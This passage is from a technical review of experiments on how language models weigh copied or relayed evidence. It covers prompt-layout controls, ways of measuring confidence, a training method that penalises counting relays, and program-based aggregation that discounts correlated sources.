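The percentages are likelihood shares. Liu and colleagues wrote two complete answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and calculated how probable the model considered each as a piece of text. If a is the answer that the 160 words support and b the other, then

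share for a = likelihood of a/(likelihood of a + likelihood of b)

If "Yes" is three times as likely as "No", its share is 75%. The models never wrote a percentage, and they might have stated a very different one if asked. The split test alone doesn't prove over-counting, because the records had numbers but no source names, and a model could reasonably assume that four records came from four sources.

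Splitting a record also lengthens the prompt, because each new record has its own heading, number and punctuation. The four-record prompts were 43 to 63 tokens longer than the one-record prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which every prompt had six numbered slots. Either one slot held all 160 words and three stayed empty, or four slots held 40 words each. Both versions had the same headings, and invisible padding at the end made the prompts the same length. The table compares the two layouts on the 138 contested questions, in percentage points.

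| Model | Gain from splitting, original layout | Gain from splitting, fixed slots | Loss from merging, original layout | Loss from merging, fixed slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.2 | 8.3 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.4 | 10.0 | 31.6 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.3 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.2 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 1.5 |

Using fixed slots removed well over half of each effect. Across both sets of questions, the remaining effects ranged from 0.6 to 13.3 points. All 16 were in the expected direction, but four had intervals that included zero. Much of the original effect apparently came from the extra records and headings. The control may overcorrect, since three visibly empty slots are unusual in a prompt and could themselves influence the model.

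For comparison, Liu and colleagues gave the models four copies of one record and measured how often the side it supported had the higher likelihood. That share was 9 to 49 percentage points higher than with a single copy. Replacing the copies with four records from different sources raised it by only a further 0.4 to 16.3 points. On the contested questions, Phi-4-mini's choices moved by 9.2 points with copies and 9.6 with separate sources, so repetition accounted for nearly all of the effect.

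Changing the order of the records could reverse a result. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues invented 48 pairs of products and wrote four short records in favour of one product in each pair. The records either all restated one advertising brief or came from separate sources, such as a laboratory and a user panel. The prompts used the six fixed slots. With the separate sources, giving each record its own slot raised Qwen3-8B's likelihood share by 41.4 points in one order and lowered it by 49.9 points in the reverse order. The average, a fall of 4.3 points, is much smaller than either change.

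Results from the first order alone would suggest that Qwen3-8B gives far more weight to sources in separate records, and results from the second alone would suggest the opposite. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that text order changed some models' choices more than separate origins did. Layout effects also differ between models. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, source headings made Qwen2.5-32B's probabilities more accurate and Gemma's less accurate.

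Averaging over two orders gives a fair overall figure, but a researcher also needs the result for each order to see a reversal like this one. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) divides the variation in a model's verdicts into differences between identical calls, prompt wordings, orders, and particular combinations of wording and order. Dividing the variation in stated log-odds in a similar way, separately for shared-source and separate-source prompts, would show whether the discount is larger than the movement from the other causes.

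### Stated, token-based and sampled confidence

How a model seems to respond can also depend on how its confidence is measured. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared three methods: asking the model to state its confidence in its answer, reading the probability it gave to the words of the answer, and asking the same question repeatedly to measure how often the answers agree. A model can answer "True" every time but state a confidence of 65%, so the third method would show more confidence than the first.

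This early study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on science, trivia and school mathematics questions. A correct supporting passage raised token-based, sampled and stated confidence. When the passage gave the right answer for a poor reason, such as a guess or a vague memory, token-based and sampled confidence rose slightly, but stated confidence didn't change significantly. On the science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence went from 92.5% without a passage to 90.2% with one of these poorly reasoned passages, although its accuracy rose from 73% to 88%. The model seems to have used the answer in the passage without reporting more confidence in it.

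The three methods also gave different results when passages contradicted the right answer. Only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly. The other two methods alone would have suggested that the contradiction did not affect GPT-4o.

Adding an irrelevant passage, taken from a different question, lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on the science questions from 85.1% to 71.4%. That is a larger fall than a correct discount for a correlation of 0.3 would cause in the standard example. Some of the fall was reasonable, because the passage also lowered accuracy from 67% to 53%. But if an estimate falls after a note about sources is added, the extra text itself might be the cause, so a control like Zhang and colleagues' irrelevant material is useful.

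Kim and colleagues measure the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, so confidence can stay high when new evidence changes the answer. Researchers who study shared sources avoid this problem by keeping the claim the same and asking only for its probability.

Different methods can also produce opposite systematic errors. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked separately whether each of three labels applied to an item. Exactly one label did, so the three probabilities should add up to 1. For Jev, a decision model, they added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probabilities were read from the first token of the answer and added up to 0.71. The model and the method both changed, so the method may not be the cause. But with errors this regular, more samples wouldn't bring either total closer to 1. Researchers comparing shared and separate sources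 should therefore use the same method for both.

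## What brings the number into line with the statement?

Prompt instructions have had mixed results. The study-grouping instruction corrected GPT-5.5's medical judgements but not Qwen's or Gemma's. Notes about copies made no difference to two small models, and the count-once instruction made the two most accurate models worse. As more thorough remedies, researchers have proposed training the model so that copies no longer change its estimate, or having the model only read the evidence while a program does the arithmetic.

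### Training on matched transcripts

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* introduces Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), which trains models on invented yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve is open. In one example, the prior is 65%. Ava, who has made 8 correct and 2 incorrect measurements before, checks the valve and finds it open. Cleo reads Ava's report and also records "open" without measuring anything. The prompt includes all of this and lists Ava's report as Cleo's source.

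The researchers treat each person's reliability as uncertain. After c correct and w incorrect measurements, a person's next measurement has a likelihood ratio of

(c + 1)/(w + 1)

Ava's ratio is 9/3, or 3, so her report raises the probability from 65% to 84.8%. Cleo's relay should not change it. A new measurement by Ben, who has been right five times and wrong once, would also have a ratio of 3 and would raise the probability to 94.4%. A second measurement by Ava would raise it only to 93.3%, because both of her results depend on her reliability.

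For each question the researchers wrote 14 versions of the transcript. Four of them show the principle:

| Reports in the transcript | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Ava's measurement | 84.8% |
| Ava's measurement, Cleo's relay | 84.8% |
| Ava's measurement, Ben's measurement | 94.4% |
| Ava's measurement, Cleo's relay, Ben's measurement | 94.4% |

Training then minimises a sum of four penalties:

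total = task + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order

The task penalty measures how far the model's estimates are from the exact posterior in seven of the transcripts. The invariance penalty applies when the estimate moves after a relay or an irrelevant report. The update penalty compares the estimate's movement after new evidence with the movement Bayes' rule requires, including when relays came before that evidence. The order penalty applies when reversing the order of two new reports changes their effect. The invariance and order penalties don't depend on the exact posterior, so a developer could in principle use them with real documents, as long as someone knows which documents are copies.

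The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, three times each on 4,000 questions. They also trained comparison versions using only the task penalty. They read each estimate from the likelihoods of "YES" and "NO" as the next word, so the results don't show what percentage a model would state.

| Measure (log-odds, except the last row) | Qwen, task penalty only | Qwen, LQET | Phi, task penalty only | Phi, LQET |
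|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement after eight relays (should be 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in the movement after new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Response to a new report rather than a copy (should be 1) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Eight relays would move the comparison version of Qwen from 50% to about 73%, and the LQET version to about 52%.

A model that had stopped updating would also do well in the first row, but the last row rules this out. It uses pairs of transcripts in which the same person reports the same result, once as a relay and once as a new measurement. The figure is the slope of the difference between the model's two estimates against the correct difference, so a model that ignored both reports would score 0. The LQET versions scored close to 0.8 and responded to the new measurement about as accurately as the comparison versions did. Schuster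 and colleagues had already trained a model to disregard a repeated table, and this control adds evidence that such training needn't make a model disregard new reports.

However, the comparison versions were at a large disadvantage because none of their seven training transcripts contained a relay. They may have learned that every report is a new measurement. A fairer comparison would have given them relays along with the exact posteriors. The results therefore show that training with labelled relays works, but not how much of the gain comes from comparing matched transcripts.

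In a single extra training run, Qwen was trained with only the task and invariance penalties. The movement after eight relays was still small (0.10), but the typical error after new evidence was 0.59, compared with 0.41 under the full method. Learning to ignore relays evidently wasn't enough to teach the model how to combine new reports, although the full method also used two more transcripts per question.

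The averages in the table don't show LQET's weakness with unfamiliar numbers. When the relay chains were longer than in training, LQET cut Qwen's error after new evidence from 0.54 to 0.05. When the priors and track records were new, it cut the error only from 0.98 to 0.87, and the estimates were slightly further from the exact posterior than the comparison version's. Every source in training had been right more often than wrong, but the test included sources with records such as zero correct measurements and three incorrect ones. A report of "open" from such a source should lower the probability that the valve is open. The models had learned which reports to count, but much less about how much weight to give a source with an unfamiliar record.

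The researchers also simulated a feedback loop in which people repeat a model's conclusion more often when the model is confident, and these repetitions are fed back into its prompt. After three rounds without new evidence, the comparison version of Qwen had moved by 1.33 on average and the LQET version by 0.38. For Phi, the figures were 1.10 and 0.10. The simulation used a fixed formula in place of real people, so it shows only that the training limits this kind of amplification if people behave as the formula assumes.

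### Learning from an ideal updater

A more general approach is to train a model to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) takes this approach and concludes that models can learn reasoning skills from examples and apply them in new domains. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of personalised recommendations, where the model has to infer what a user wants from their choices over several interactions. Without specific training, models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

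Each choice in this task is a new observation of the user's preferences, and nobody relays an earlier one, so the task has no dependent evidence of the kind at issue here. A model could learn to update well on such examples and still treat every message as a new observation. The comparison versions in the LQET experiment also learned from exact posteriors without relays, and they barely distinguished a copy from a new report. They were small models on a different task, so Bayesian teaching might not have the same result.

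### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes that a language model read each source separately and return the conclusion it supports, a reliability class, a reason and a record of where the material came from. A program then combines these results with a fixed formula, which works even when the numbers are unfamiliar. Wu doesn't ask the model how confident it is, because stated confidence is poorly calibrated. The reliability class depends instead on features anyone can check, such as the source's length and whether the model gave a reason grounded in the text.

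Past cases with known outcomes supply a likelihood ratio for each class. The program adds the logarithms of the ratios, but first it puts sources with a common origin into a block and multiplies each block's total by a discount:

log-odds = prior log-odds + sum over blocks of [discount × total for the block]

discount = 1/[1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of reports in the block and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The discount comes from the formula for normally distributed errors.

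Suppose four reports support the claim that a factory will close. Three come from one local official, and the fourth comes from a supplier with no connection to the official. The prior probability of closure is 50%, each report is right 65% of the time, and the official's reports have a correlation of 0.3.

| Block | Total log-likelihood ratio | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official (three reports) | 1.857 | 0.625 | 1.161 |
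| Supplier (one report) | 0.619 | 1 | 0.619 |
| Sum | 2.476 | | 1.780 |

With the discount, the program gives log-odds of 1.780, or a probability of 85.6%, compared with 92.2% without it. If the reports came from the two-stage process, the exact posterior would be 84.2%, so the discount removes most of the over-counting.

The discount is less accurate when a source's reports disagree. If two of the official's reports support the claim and one denies it, the block's total is 0.619, which the discount reduces to 0.387. On its own, that gives a probability of 59.6%, but the exact posterior under the two-stage process is 65%, because a two-to-one split should keep the full weight of one report. Wu presents the discount as an approximation between independence and copying, and it suits numerical estimates better than yes-or-no reports.

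Adding up votes is a simpler alternative, but it ignores the sources that didn't support the claim. In Wu's example, the prior is 20%, and a reader supports a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If two of three independent sources support the claim, its probability is about 39%. If two of six do, it is about 0.1%, although the number of votes is the same. A lack of support counts as evidence here only because the system asked every source about the claim, so a document that a search never found wouldn't count for or against it.

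Wu hasn't tested the formula in practice. The system behind the paper's results adds weights that its developer set by hand, and the experiments compare ways of reading the sources while keeping the same combining rule. On 33 cases, 77% of the labels were correct when the model read the sources separately, compared with 65% when it read them all in one prompt. But the model also missed more of the right labels when it read them separately, and the overall scores were identical. The readings weren't fully separate, because the model saw summaries of earlier sources. An error in one reading could therefore spread to the next, which makes the readings dependent even when the documents are unrelated.

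### A test with invented companies

Bara's experiments with company memos test this kind of discount. With 32 readings of one memo, the 95% intervals from the formula that assumed independence contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. A second program used information about which readings came from the same memo, and applied the discount with a correlation of 0.33, estimated from 100 other companies. With 1 to 32 readings, its intervals contained the true revenue 85% to 94% of the time.

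The remaining shortfall came largely from the model's tendency to misread a memo in the same way each time. Once the program also corrected for this, the figure stayed between 94% and 95.3%. Bara added this correction after the first one fell short, but set its size using the separate companies, so the good fit isn't just a result of tuning.

Another test held the number of readings at 16 and increased the number of memos. With one memo, the intervals contained the truth 40% of the time when the program assumed independence and 86% when it used the discount. With 16 memos, both figures were 92.7%. The discount therefore did no harm when the evidence was independent, whereas the count-once instruction did.

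### Explicit updating on real forecasts

Real questions are harder because the program also needs good likelihood ratios. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared explicit calculation with a language model's own updating on 80 forecasting questions. A search agent gathered text over up to ten steps. In its normal mode, the agent kept a written summary of the evidence and a probability, and revised both after each step without a formula.

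For the explicit version, Murphy asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it weren't. If r₁ and r₀ are the two ratings, the evidence adds

exponent × log[(r₁ + 0.5)/(r₀ + 0.5)]

to the log-odds. The exponent, which Murphy calls a tempering coefficient, softens the update because search results often overlap. Ratings of 8 and 4 give a log-likelihood ratio of 0.636, about the weight of one report that is right 65% of the time. With an exponent of 0.35, this shrinks to 0.223, enough to move 50% to 55.5%.

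The table shows the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Method | Best exponent | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, with no update | – | 63.08 |
| Ratings of each batch on its own | 0.05 | 63.11 |
| Ratings that take all earlier searches and results into account | 0.00 | 63.08 |
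| Ratings of short summaries, given the agent's notes and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.73 |
| Model's own verbal update | – | 70.38 |

The verbal update clearly did best, even though Murphy chose each exponent on the same 80 questions, which favours the explicit methods. Its Brier score was 0.088, compared with 0.117 for the best explicit method.

Overlapping evidence probably isn't the main reason for the low exponents. Ratings that take earlier results into account should already allow for the overlap, so if they were accurate, the best exponent would be 1. With the full earlier text it was 0, so the ratings were useless or worse. Murphy also tried asking for the log-likelihood ratio directly, but the answers were too large and often had the wrong sign. The problem was therefore the model's judgement of the evidence, which later arithmetic can't correct. In this setting, moving the calculation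 to a program meant relying on the model's poor explicit judgement instead of its fairly good implicit judgement.

Correcting for dependence with a single exponent also weakens independent evidence. In the factory example, an exponent of 0.675 would bring the four reports to the exact 84.2%. But it would lower the probability after the supplier's report alone from 65% to 60.3%, although nothing else depends on that report. To avoid this, the program needs information on which reports belong together.

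### Supplying the groups and the correlation

Programs often compare the text of reports to find those with a common origin. Bara tested how this can go wrong, using four reports that came either from one memo or from four separate memos. After the model had made its revenue estimates, Bara replaced the model's explanations with prepared text, in either similar or different wording. A deduplication program then grouped reports with similar explanations and treated each group as one piece of evidence.

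Wording the reports differently raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Drawing them from four origins instead of one raised it by only 0.04, which could be due to chance. The program wrongly merged 62% of pairs of similarly worded reports from separate memos and wrongly separated 85% of pairs of differently worded reports from the same memo. No similarity threshold could bring both error rates below 84%.

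The test was deliberately hard. The prepared explanations contained nothing specific to the memo behind them, so the program could not find their true origin from the text. Real reports often share names, figures or mistakes that reveal their source. The experiment shows that similar wording can mislead a deduplication program, but not how often this happens in practice.

The program needs a correlation even when the grouping is perfect. The next table shows the results of Wu's formula for the four factory reports under different assumptions.

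| What the program assumes | Probability of closure |
|---|---|
| Correct groups, correlation of 0 | 92.2% |
| Correct groups, correlation of 0.3 | 85.6% |
| Correct groups, correlation of 0.6 | 81.2% |
| Correct groups, correlation of 1 | 77.5% |
| Supplier wrongly grouped with the official, correlation of 0.3 | 78.6% |

A single wrong assignment makes the result seven points worse here, about as much as ignoring the dependence. Bara could estimate the correlation because the true revenues of 100 invented companies were known. Wu would estimate it from past cases with known outcomes. Someone who pastes four news reports into a chat window has neither the true values nor a set of past cases, and the reports' writers may have reasons to hide a common source.

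A language model could supply the missing groups and correlation itself. Strong models can often identify shared origins when asked, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol inferred reasonable discounts from verbal descriptions of dependence. If a program took the model's groups and correlation as input, the final number would automatically match the model's statement, even when the statement was wrong. None of the experiments with training or outside calculation tested this combination of a model's own judgments and a program.

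LQET depends on the same information, because its prompts always label relays correctly. The researchers didn't test missing or false labels. A model that has learned to give relays no weight would presumably also ignore a new measurement if the prompt mislabelled it as a relay.
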